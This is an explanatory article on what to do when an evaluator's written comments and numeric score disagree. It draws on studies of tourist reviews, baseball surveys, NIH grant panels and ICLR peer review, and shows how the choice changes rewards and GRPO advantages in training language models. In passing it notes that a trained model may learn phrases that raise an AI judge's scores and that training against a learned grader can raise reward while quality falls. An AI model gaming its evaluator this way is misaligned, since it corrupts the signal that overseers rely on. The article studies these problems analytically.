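# When an evaluator's written comments and numeric scores disagree, which should training trust

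## What it means for comments and a score to disagree

People who evaluate work often give both a score and written comments. A grant reviewer grades an application and explains the grade. A senior doctor rates a trainee and adds a paragraph. Language models now do the same job, often on the output of other language models. The score and the comments usually agree. When they don't, whoever acts on the evaluation has to decide which to believe. In AI development, that choice can directly affect a model's later behaviour, because the evaluation can become the reward used to train it.

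In an invented example, an expert reviews a language model's analysis of a drug trial: "Well organised and easy to follow. But it counts the same forty patients in both the treated and the untreated group, so the main comparison means nothing. 8/10." A training system that uses the number gives the model a reward of 8, while one that estimates the score a reader would expect from the words alone might give it a 2. The reward of 8 will probably teach the model to write more analyses like this one, and the reward of 2 to write fewer. Human reviewers contradict their own comments often enough that one journal's guidance, *Supporting Effective Peer Review at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science*, warns them against listing fatal flaws and then recommending acceptance.

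The score is the number, grade or preference label that an evaluator gives, and the comments are the written assessment. Comments from a machine evaluator are called a critique, though papers also call them rationales or explanations. The text-implied score is the score that a human or machine reader would infer from the comments alone, which is 2 in the invented review. A mismatch is a gap between the given score and the text-implied score that is larger than ordinary noise. A six-point gap on a ten-point scale qualifies. A one-point gap usually does not, since the same expert might well score the same work one point differently next week.

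Reliability is how closely repeated or independent evaluations of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a signal tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A reviewer who gives every paper a 7 is perfectly reliable, but those scores don't help an editor tell good papers from bad ones. Leniency is a tendency to evaluate work more favourably than it deserves. Gaming occurs when the evaluator or the person being evaluated changes an evaluation signal without a matching change in quality. Leniency and gaming can each affect the score, the comments or both.

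### Reading a score out of the comments

A text-implied score has to come from some reader, and researchers have used people, word counts and language models for the job.

In human coding, several people read the same comments under a shared set of written rules, a codebook, and each assigns a value without consulting the others. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha then summarises their agreement:

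$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Human coding is slow, and even careful coders differ because some passages can be read in more than one way.

Counting sentiment words is quicker. A program tallies the words in a text that appear on a list of positive and negative words, and it gives the same answer every time. But Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that mechanical rules of this kind typically gain repeatability by losing validity. The expert's review, for example, contains two compliments and hardly a negative word, so a tally would misclassify it as praise. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*,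 tested word counts on 213 news headlines that people had rated for sentiment and four emotions. The counts correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22 to 0.30, even with a correction for phrases such as "not happy", while three GPT models of the time reached 0.56 to 0.77.

A language model processes the whole passage, so it may notice that the double-counted patients invalidate the analysis. On simple judgments, recent models do about as well as people. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They classified the texts themselves and had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers do the same under identical instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated on texts that had also divided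 the students. The questions were yes-or-no, though, and telling a 6 from a 7 is a different task.

Every reader makes errors, and an analyst can easily mistake them for a fault in the comments. Write $s$ for the given score, $t$ for the score that the comments really convey, and $\hat t$ for the reader's estimate of it. Then

$$s-\hat t=(s-t)+(t-\hat t).$$

The analyst observes only the left-hand side, $s-\hat t$. On the right, $s-t$ is real disagreement between the evaluator's score and comments, and $t-\hat t$ is misreading. Treating $t$ as a single value is itself a simplification, since careful people may differ about it. Random misreadings average out over many reviews, but consistent bias doesn't. If a reader deducts too much for every complaint, the analyst will keep finding mismatches in the same direction and may wrongly conclude that evaluators score too kindly or write too harshly.

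In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. Those models are old by now, but the remedy does not depend on the model. When the team used 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. A hand-coded sample is a reasonable minimum for anyone who reports how often comments and scores disagree.

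### Why the number and the words part company

Many mismatches between comments and scores can arise without bad faith, partly because evaluators use scales differently. One reviewer may reserve an 8 for exceptional work while another gives it to anything competent, so a reader who assumes a common scale will find mismatches even where each reviewer has been consistent. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) treats each reviewer's distortion of the scale as arbitrary and unknown. A common response to the problem is to discard the scores and keep only the order in which each reviewer ranks things.

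Evaluators also weigh criteria differently. The expert may have noticed the double-counting but cared more about clear writing. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) cites the observation that reviewers weigh criteria differently even when they receive identical instructions. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated the effect at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers rate a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also give it an overall score. They used all the reviews to learn how the community turns the three ratings into an overall score, assuming only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Then they compared each reviewer's overall score with the one that the community's mapping would produce. They estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer followed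 that mapping. The estimate relies on a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions. It also compares only numbers, and written comments leave even more room for personal weighting.

A single score also can't convey a mixed view. If an evaluator finds the prose excellent and the statistics worthless, a middling score such as 5 describes neither the prose nor the statistics.

Politeness affects comments more than scores. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, supervisors softened half of their negative remarks to trainee doctors, compared with 15% of their positive ones. Reviewers of conference papers have their own polite habits. The students in *Please don't expose me* described giving classmates generic praise followed by one mild suggestion. One student sometimes wrote a blunt version and gave it to the instructor to pass on.

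Like that student, many evaluators have two audiences. Journal reviewers commonly send comments to the authors and a recommendation, sometimes with confidential remarks, to the editor. *Transparency in peer review* (O'Brien, Artino and colleagues, 2021) checked whether reviewers for a medical education journal told authors and the editor different things. Across 86 reviews that recommended rejection, content aligned in 80% and tone in 91%. But 38 of those reviewers had written nothing to the editor, and the study counted their reviews as aligned. Among the other 48, the figures work out to roughly 65% for content and 83% for tone.

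Other mismatches serve someone's interests. Where buyers and sellers rate each other, a low score invites a low score in return, so an unhappy buyer may give five stars and put the complaint in the text, or leave it out. A reviewer who wants a rival's paper to fail can lower the score without having to justify it and keep the comments bland. The person being evaluated can also influence the score, by pleading for five stars or, if the evaluator is a machine, by learning which phrases raise its scores.

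The direction of the gap between a score and its comments gives some hint of the cause. Leniency and fear of retaliation tend to make the score more favorable than the comments, while politeness makes the comments more favorable than the score. This is only a hint, because strict scoring with frank comments produces the same gap as fair scoring with polite comments.

### Two measurements from customer feedback

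Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, compared star ratings with text in 16,156 English-language reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions. They treated one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive, and had a language model sort the text into the same classes. They counted a mismatch wherever the two classes differed, and found 3,005 mismatches (18.6% of the reviews), which fell into six patterns.

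| Text | Stars | Name of the pattern | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Neutral | Conservative Rater | 38.4% |
| Neutral | Positive | Obligatory 5-Star | 28.3% |
| Negative | Neutral | Frustrated Neutral | 16.9% |
| Negative | Positive | Polite Inflator | 7.3% |
| Neutral | Negative | Harsh Deflator | 5.3% |
| Positive | Negative | Punitive Rater | 3.7% |

Outright contradictions, where positive text comes with negative stars or the reverse, make up 11% of the mismatches, or about 2% of all reviews. The rest involve the neutral class, where a slight misreading is enough to create a mismatch.

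The headline mismatch rate deserves some suspicion because the reader model, which had learned from tweets, classified only 83% of 300 hand-labelled test reviews correctly. With that error rate, it would report a mismatch in about 17% of reviews even if every tourist's stars fitted the text. Abaiyan and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged cases may be model error, but they did not check them by hand. They argue that the gaps are systematic because a few patterns dominate, but a classifier's mistakes also fall into patterns. Their better evidence is that the patterns change with experience. The Conservative Rater's share rises from 27.4% among novice reviewers to 40.4% among those with more than 100 contributions, which fits the idea that experienced reviewers save top marks for exceptional places. However, experienced reviewers may also write subtler prose that the model classifies less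 accurately.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used surveys from about 10,000 baseball fans, who rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then answered a prompt that repeated their number and asked why they had chosen it. GPT-4.1 read only the explanation and estimated the number. Its estimates were within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time, but they were 0.96 points too low on average, and 1.64 too low for fans who had given a 7 or 8. Random variation between runs cannot explain the shortfall, because two runs on the same explanation gave the same estimate 87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point.

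Hong and colleagues explain the gap by what fans consider when answering each question. Fans asked for a number judge the whole day, including pleasures too routine to mention and a long attachment to the club. When they are asked for reasons, they recall whatever stood out, which is often a queue or the price of parking. One fan wrote, "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2," and the model predicted a 2.

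The fans may have scored too kindly, or the model may penalise complaints too heavily because it learned from product reviews, where complaints and low ratings go together. A follow-up by the same team bears on the second explanation. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave 9,961 of the texts to four combinations of prompt and model. The average shortfall from the fans' scores ranged from 0.83 points, with a prompt that warned against over-penalising minor complaints, to 1.18 points, with the same prompt on a smaller model. The texts and the fans' scores were the same each time, so the 0.35-point spread must come from the differences in prompt and model.

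The remaining 0.83 is harder to explain. The team's explanation relies heavily on the difference between a verdict and a salient memory, which is plausible. But every reader was a GPT model, so the readers may share a bias, and no human coders read the texts for comparison. All three researchers also belong to Dimension Labs, the firm whose platform did the scoring. The kind of text mattered far more than the choice of prompt or model. With the best set-up, estimates fell within a point for 86% of texts whose only sentiment keywords were positive, and for 44% of those whose only keywords were negative. About 42% of the texts contained no sentiment keyword, which limits what keyword counts can show.

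The two studies also differ in the direction of the disagreement. In the best baseball run, the text was below the score in 86% of the misses larger than a point. Among the tourists, the text was more positive than the star rating in 47% of mismatches, a nearly even split. A correction fitted to one group would therefore mislead if applied to the other.

### From an evaluation to a training signal

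Engineers call the model in training the policy. A common way to train it on human judgments runs as follows.

1. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An evaluator marks the better one. This mark is a preference label, and it counts as a score although it is not a number.
3. Engineers use many such labels to train a reward model, a model whose verdicts can serve as the reward in training.
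4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model grades them, and the training algorithm makes the well-graded ones more likely.

In the usual version of the third step, the reward model gives answers A and B the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training adjusts it so that

$$P(\text{evaluator prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

fits the labels. Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Nothing that the evaluator wrote enters the formula. If the expert had preferred the flawed trial analysis for its clarity, the reward model would learn from the preference and never receive the objection.

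An AI judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, and it can replace the human or the reward model. It typically writes a critique and gives a score, and the score becomes the reward. Engineers could instead infer a reward from the critique, or combine the two, weighting each according to how valid it is. Training against any learned grader risks over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. An oversight pipeline is the whole process from evaluating a model's outputs to training it, flagging a problem or approving its use.

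The algorithm still needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the policy. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers one prompt $G$ times, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

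The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the full method, which also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose the policy writes four analyses of the drug trial, and the expert scores them 8, 6, 4 and 2. The squared distances from the mean of 5 are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. Now suppose the comments agree with the scores except on the first analysis, the one with the double-counted patients. Its text-implied score is 2.

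| Analysis | Reward from score | Advantage | Reward from comments | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts patients twice | 8 | +1.34 | 2 | −0.90 |
| Second | 6 | +0.45 | 6 | +1.51 |
| Third | 4 | −0.45 | 4 | +0.30 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1.34 | 2 | −0.90 |

The flawed analysis goes from the most encouraged to tied for last. The third also changes sign, even though the expert's opinion of it is the same in both columns, so one mismatch changes what the model learns from the whole group.

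Only some kinds of leniency do harm. If the expert adds two points to all four scores, the mean rises by two and the advantages stay the same. Stretching or squeezing the scale also leaves the advantages unchanged, provided that one evaluator grades the whole group. Leniency towards only some of the answers distorts the advantages. Leniency also does harm when it gives every answer the same score, because four 8s have a standard deviation of zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

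Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the point for right-or-wrong rewards from an automatic checker. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the update scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.5 for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, whether all right or all wrong. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Likewise, if an evaluator writes four different, honest comments but scores all four answers 8, the group produces no update unless the pipeline reads the comments.

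## Grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, have to defend their scores to colleagues who have just heard their comments. Nobody asked the tourists and baseball fans to explain a mismatch between their ratings and comments.

NIH assigns each application to about three scientists. Working alone, each writes a critique of its strengths and weaknesses and gives it a preliminary overall score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Staff average these scores and drop the half of the applications with the worst averages. For each remaining application, the assigned reviewers announce their scores and summarise their critiques, the whole panel discusses the application, and the assigned reviewers announce final scores. The other members then score privately. By convention they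 stay within the assigned reviewers' range or say that they are leaving it. The average of everyone's scores, multiplied by ten, informs the funding decision.

When discussion changes an assigned reviewer's score, NIH asks that reviewer to revise the written comments to match, so some mismatches that existed before the meeting probably don't appear in the final file. The studies below examined this procedure, and NIH has since changed parts of it. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a hostile account by anonymous current and former staff, lists 18 months of changes.

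### Four panels, one set of applications

Researchers can't watch real NIH meetings because they are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up and filmed four panels of their own for *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and used 25 real cancer-research applications with the applicants' names changed. NIH had funded 16 of these when first submitted and the other nine after revision, and the panels saw the original versions. Three panels met in a hotel near Chicago and the fourth met by video. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 78% rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one.

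The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common threshold for reliable data.

| Scores | Agreement within panels (average) | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion clearly increased agreement within each panel, although the convention about staying in range guarantees some of the agreement in the last row. Pier and colleagues also conclude that discussion reduced agreement between panels, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the 0.231 covers all 25 applications, while the figures below it cover only those that were discussed. An endnote gives a preliminary figure of −0.012 for the discussed applications alone. On that basis, the panels had no agreement with one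 another before discussion and almost none afterwards.

The team's other evidence comes from the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the 0.71 figure leaves out the panels that had liked it least. With those panels included, the preliminary gap in the published scores is about 1.3 points, the same as after discussion. This comparison is also imperfect, because a gap across more panels is naturally wider. It is safer to conclude that discussion created agreement within panels but not between them.

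### Challenging a score that doesn't fit the comments

The films partly show how the agreement came about. Pier and colleagues call it "score calibration talk" when panel members discuss what a score means or whether a reviewer has used it properly. They found 71 instances, lasting about 31 minutes in total. In 56, a reviewer volunteered a reason for a score, and in the other 15 someone challenged a reviewer's score, often because it didn't fit the comments. One panelist told a reviewer, "Your comments are meaner than your score", and the reviewer carried on without responding.

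Other challenges had more effect. In one, a panelist told a reviewer that his summary sounded like a 5, although he had given the application a 4, which is a better score at NIH. He admitted the mismatch, listed some strengths, and agreed when she asked whether he was using the 4 to encourage the applicants. His score combined a judgment of the work with encouragement, and a model trained only on the number could not separate the two.

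The clearest case is an application the study calls Molloy. Two panels each gave it a preliminary average of 3.0. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. All three reviewers immediately changed their scores to 5, and the panel's final score was 50, compared with 30 from the other panel. The chair's remark was an opinion about which score suited the concerns and added no new facts about the application.

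According to the published figures, the assigned reviewers' average score got worse in 26 of the 41 discussions and better in four. That fits the idea that the preliminary scores were more lenient than the comments. However, the bottom half of applications had already been eliminated, so some of the remaining ones had probably been lucky in their first scores and were likely to score worse later anyway.

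Panels with more score calibration talk also converged more, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between challenges alone and convergence was 0.86. The number of challenges correlated at 0.98 with the number of changed scores, compared with 0.11 for volunteered explanations. These correlations are based on only four panels, so a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and the 0.86 falls short. The panel with a single challenge was also the smallest and the only one to meet by video. Pier and colleagues warn against strong inferences and do not claim that the talk caused the changes.

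### Turning criticisms into numbers

A challenge like the chair's assumes that a given set of criticisms has a proper score. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) tested whether reviewers translate criticisms into scores in the same way. They coded the strengths and weaknesses that 43 reviewers had listed for 25 applications before meeting, and compared them with the preliminary ratings. They found no agreement between reviewers on the ratings, with an estimated reliability of zero and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. They also found no agreement in the written evaluations, so the comments were no more reliable than the scores.

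The team also found that reviewers had no common rule for turning the strengths and weaknesses they listed into a rating. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university news report, quotes Pier as saying that reviewers were "internally very consistent". Each reviewer tended to give worse ratings to applications in which they found more weaknesses, but two reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses could give one good rating and one poor one.

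A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose reviewer $i$ turns $w$ weaknesses into a score by the rule

$$s_i = a_i + b_i w,$$

where $a_i$ is the reviewer's starting point and $b_i$ is the penalty for each weakness. Reviewer A starts at 2 and adds half a point per weakness, while reviewer B starts at 1 and adds a whole point. If both list the same six weaknesses, A gives a 5 and B gives a 7. Each is consistent, and they agree about the application's faults. If colleagues persuade B to come down to 5, the panel agrees on a number and has learned nothing about the application.

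The evidence for the model is limited. The 43 reviewers gave 83 ratings, about two each, which is too few to estimate any one reviewer's rule. Counting weaknesses also treats them all alike, although the double-counted patients in the drug trial would outweigh any number of small complaints. Some of the apparent inconsistency between reviewers may therefore be a sensible response to how serious the weaknesses were.

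A larger dataset allows a direct comparison of words and scores. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used reviews by 412 scientists, who each evaluated three of 48 NIH proposals. On average, about 26 people had reviewed each proposal. The reliability of the average of $n$ reviewers depends on $R_1$, the reliability of one reviewer:

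$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

The team estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. They also counted words in the reviewers' comments in nine categories, such as praise, criticism and ability. Three reviewers' counts had a reliability of essentially zero, and reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Individual reviewers had a consistent style, so the counts depended more on who wrote the comments than on the proposal.

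This result favours the scores, but only over comments read by counting words, which is a crude method. Word counts did badly on the news headlines that Rathje and colleagues tested, and Forscher and colleagues accept that a method sensitive to context might find more agreement. A better method would still need to allow for differences in writing habits between fields. In *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026) classified more than 1.3 million sentences from Swiss grant reviews and found that those in the social sciences and humanities were longer and more critical than those in other fields.

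### Why good applications are hard to tell apart

It would be a mistake to conclude from these studies that NIH scores are random. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications:

$$R_1=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between applications and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among reviewers of the same application. If all the applications are good, $\tau^2$ is small and reliability falls, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Every application in the Pier and Forscher studies eventually received funding.

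*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a reanalysis that used the full range of applications from two sources and found reliabilities of about 0.6. In the NIH data, which cover 2,076 applications, one reviewer's preliminary score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. The estimate dropped to zero when the analysts kept only about the best two-thirds of applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar pattern elsewhere, with pairs of reviewers agreeing about whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for weaker applications but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones.

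NIH scores can therefore separate poor applications from good ones, but have trouble separating the good from the excellent. Model training may run into the same trouble, because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality. Better-qualified reviewers may not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined factors including reviewers' experience and expertise in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, and found that most effects were small. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences often disagree too.

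### Does discussion add information?

Defenders of panels can reply that members change their scores because they learn something from the discussion. In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers generally said that discussion clarified differences of opinion and informed members who had not read the application closely, though some complained of uneven focus. One of the filmed exchanges also supports this view. A reviewer improved his score from 5 to 3 after hearing a colleague describe an application's strengths, and said he had been too harsh.

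But discussion did not move the four filmed panels towards each other. If it mainly uncovered facts about an application, it ought to have, because the facts are the same for every panel. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research scheme, reports high agreement both before and after reviewers met, so discussion had little room to improve it.

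This argument isn't conclusive. One panel might include a statistician who spots a fatal error that the other panels miss, and its score would then be more valid because it differed from theirs. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test whether scores from before or after discussion better predict some later measure of quality.

The available studies of validity use NIH's percentile rankings, which do not separate the effect of discussion from the reviewers' first opinions. Li and Agha, whose 2015 study appears in an annotated edition as *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested whether the rankings predict later results. A ranking about ten points worse was associated with 19% fewer publications in the top 1%, according to figures that the blog Nintil quotes from their paper. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* is more pessimistic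 and stresses how little peer review can do when a funder accepts only about one application in ten.

Social pressure probably accounts for some of the movement in scores. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, note that panel members anchor their scores to those that the assigned reviewers announce. The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, describes an experiment in which evaluators saw other people's scores and could then revise their own. Unfavourable scores influenced them more than favourable ones. A pipeline that lets evaluators confer should therefore keep their earlier scores and comments, since the group may have influenced the later ones more.

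### Applicant sex in the words and the scores

If bias affected comments and scores equally, comparing the two would not reveal it. Some NIH data suggest that bias pushes them in opposite directions. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, summarise two text analyses by Kaatz and colleagues. The first covered 443 reviews of applications that NIH initially rejected and later funded. Reviews of women's applications contained more words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", and reviews of men's contained more negative words.

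The second analysis compared words with scores in 739 reviews of applications from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. When women applied to renew an existing grant, reviewers were more likely to praise their ability and use words such as "outstanding" than they were for men, but gave the applications worse scores. The men and women had similar productivity and backgrounds. Carnes and Pier suggest that reviewers may hold women to a different standard, so that "outstanding" is weaker praise when they apply it to a woman. If so, a system that inferred scores from the comments would rate the women's applications higher than the reviewers did, while a system that used the given scores would keep any bias in them.

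Those analyses can't show that the applicant's sex caused the difference, because the men and women had submitted different applications. Forscher et al. (2019) avoided that problem by putting names suggesting a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman on otherwise identical copies of the 48 proposals. They found little or no race or gender bias in the initial evaluations. Their experiment, whose data were later used for the reliability figures above, is stronger evidence than the word counts from one university, but it covers only the reviews that scientists write alone, before panel discussion can change their scores.

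## Conference paper reviews at ICLR

Unlike NIH, the machine-learning conference ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) publishes reviews and scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so researchers can compare written comments with scores across tens of thousands of papers.

A few reviewers each write about a paper's strengths and weaknesses and give it an overall score. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and a senior researcher called the area chair weighs everything and decides whether to accept the paper. From 2022 to 2025 the possible scores were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with 5 meaning a marginal reject and 6 a marginal accept. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compares 112,001 pairs of scores for the same paper and finds that 34% matched and 20% differed by at least four points. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 30% of decisions at ICLR 2026 would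 flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved one step on the scale, assuming that the conference simply accepts the papers with the highest average scores.

### Predicting decisions from scores or from comments

Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, asked whether scores or text better predict whether ICLR accepts a paper. Wen collected over 30,000 submissions from 2021 to 2025, trained simple models on those from 2022 to 2024, and tested them on 10,512 from 2025. Some models received only the scores and others only the text. Wen also gave the task to four language models without training them for it.

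The best model that used scores predicted acceptance decisions correctly 91% of the time. Predicting acceptance whenever the average score was above 5.8 was right 90.65% of the time. The best result from text was 81%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro reading only the "weaknesses" sections of the reviews. Because ICLR rejects most papers, always answering "reject" would have been right about 68% of the time, so the best result from text was 13 points above that baseline and the best result from scores was 23 points above it.

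Wen concludes that review text is considerably less reliable than scores. But the experiment is closer to a test of validity than of reliability. It uses the conference's decision as a proxy for the paper's quality, which is awkward because the scores helped produce that decision.

### Scores help to make the decisions they predict

If reviewers wrote careful comments but chose their scores at random, and chairs accepted every paper with an average score above 5.8, the scores would predict every decision perfectly. The comments would be useless for predicting decisions, even though only they had anything to do with quality.

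ICLR chairs follow the average score closely, though not blindly. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee, 2020) found that the average score matched almost 90% of ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2019. Wen's 90.65% therefore partly reflects chairs' reliance on the average. Chairs also read the comments, which gives the text some of the same advantage in predicting decisions, but they can sort papers by average score in seconds.

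Wen adds to the problem by counting a paper as rejected if its authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews. The published counts for 2025 imply that about 2,900 of the 7,813 rejections, more than a third, were withdrawals of this kind. Many of those authors probably withdrew because their scores were low, in which case the scores determined the outcome before a chair made a decision.

Sun and Kejriwal's *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction* is a smaller study with the same weakness, but it gives a better idea of what the comments contribute in close cases. It covers 775 papers from ICLR 2019 whose scores all lay between 4 and 7, of which the conference had accepted 246. Of the 246 papers with the highest average scores, 203 had been accepted. Of the 246 with the most positive comments, as judged by an older language model called BERT, 137 had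 been accepted. A random selection of 246 would have included about 78 accepted papers. The comments clearly contained information about the decisions, even where the scores were middling.

### The same reader with scores or with comments

Wen's headline figures also come from different kinds of model, the 91% from one trained on past ICLR decisions and the 81% from a language model with no such training. The four language models allow a fairer comparison, because each made predictions from scores alone, from comments alone and from both. Wen tried three versions of the comments (the initial review, the weaknesses, and the strengths with the weaknesses), and the table gives each model's best result.

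| Model | Scores only | Comments only | Scores and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 78% | 80% |

On average the scores are ahead by 3 points instead of 10, and for one model the comments do better. Taking the best of three versions somewhat overstates how well the comments do. With the initial reviews, the models averaged 74%, 8 points behind the scores.

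None of these gaps is precise. Wen does not state how many papers the language models judged, but all their results are whole percentages, which suggests about 100. With a sample of that size, a result of 81% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

Wen trained a network on both the scores and the text, and it reached 86.8%, worse than the 91% from scores alone. Wen takes this as further evidence that the text is noisy. But a model that used its inputs well could ignore useless text, so the drop is better evidence that the network was weak than that the text is noisy.

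How well comments predict scores also depends on the model used. In *NLPEER*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) trained language models to infer a reviewer's score from the review and the paper's abstract. On reviews from a system that serves computational-linguistics conferences, always guessing the average score gave a typical error of 0.45 points. A model trained on 30% of the training reviews did about as well, at 0.44, while one trained on all of them reached 0.37. Both models were tested on the same comments, so the improvement came from the extra training, and a text model's accuracy is only a lower limit on what the comments convey.

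### Politeness and the single low score

Wen attributes the text's poor performance to politeness. Using a dictionary of positive and negative words, with some allowance for grammar, Wen measured the sentiment of reviews on 33 aspects of a paper, such as novelty and writing quality. Positive words outnumbered negative ones on nearly every aspect, even in reviews of rejected papers. Wen's explanation draws on the politeness principle from linguistics, which holds that people soften criticism to spare the listener's feelings. On this account, the compliments hide the rejection from both authors and language models.

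A surplus of positive words in reviews is poor evidence that politeness hides the reviewer's verdict, though reviewers surely are polite. Reviews normally summarise the paper, and a neutral summary of a "robust and efficient method" contains two positive words. More importantly, readers can discount politeness that is common to all reviews. The comments lose information only if reviewers are so much kinder about bad papers that those reviews resemble the reviews of good ones.

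Wen finds considerable overlap between the two groups, but other studies find clear differences. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a classifier on about 2,600 hand-labelled sentences and found more positive sentiment about accepted papers on all eight aspects, and more negative sentiment about rejected papers on every aspect except originality. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that reviewers write more about the weaknesses of rejected papers and the strengths of accepted ones.

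Wen's results also allow a rough test of whether compliments mislead the language models. If they do, the models should do better when they see only the weaknesses. Gemini and Qwen-turbo did improve, by 5 and 6 points, but GPT-5 and Claude got worse, by 2 and 6, and the average barely changed. This gives the explanation little support, but doesn't rule it out, because reviewers can also be polite when they list weaknesses.

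Wen also examines papers that are hard to classify. The abstract defines these as the 9% that the score models get wrong, but the analysis uses rejected papers that the text models predicted ICLR would accept. These rejected papers averaged 5.63, and most of their reviewers tended to be fairly positive while one scored the paper much lower. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3 would fit this pattern. Wen calls this a veto effect, in which one strong objection outweighs the other reviewers' approval.

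The lowest score may well act as a veto, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The typical hard case averages 5.63, so a simple cut-off of 5.8 would reject it without giving the lowest score any special weight. To demonstrate a veto, Wen would need to compare accepted and rejected papers with the same average. Sun and Kejriwal come closer. Among their middling papers, rejected ones had more widely spread scores than accepted ones, with an average standard deviation of 0.80 compared with 0.59, but they didn't hold the average constant either.

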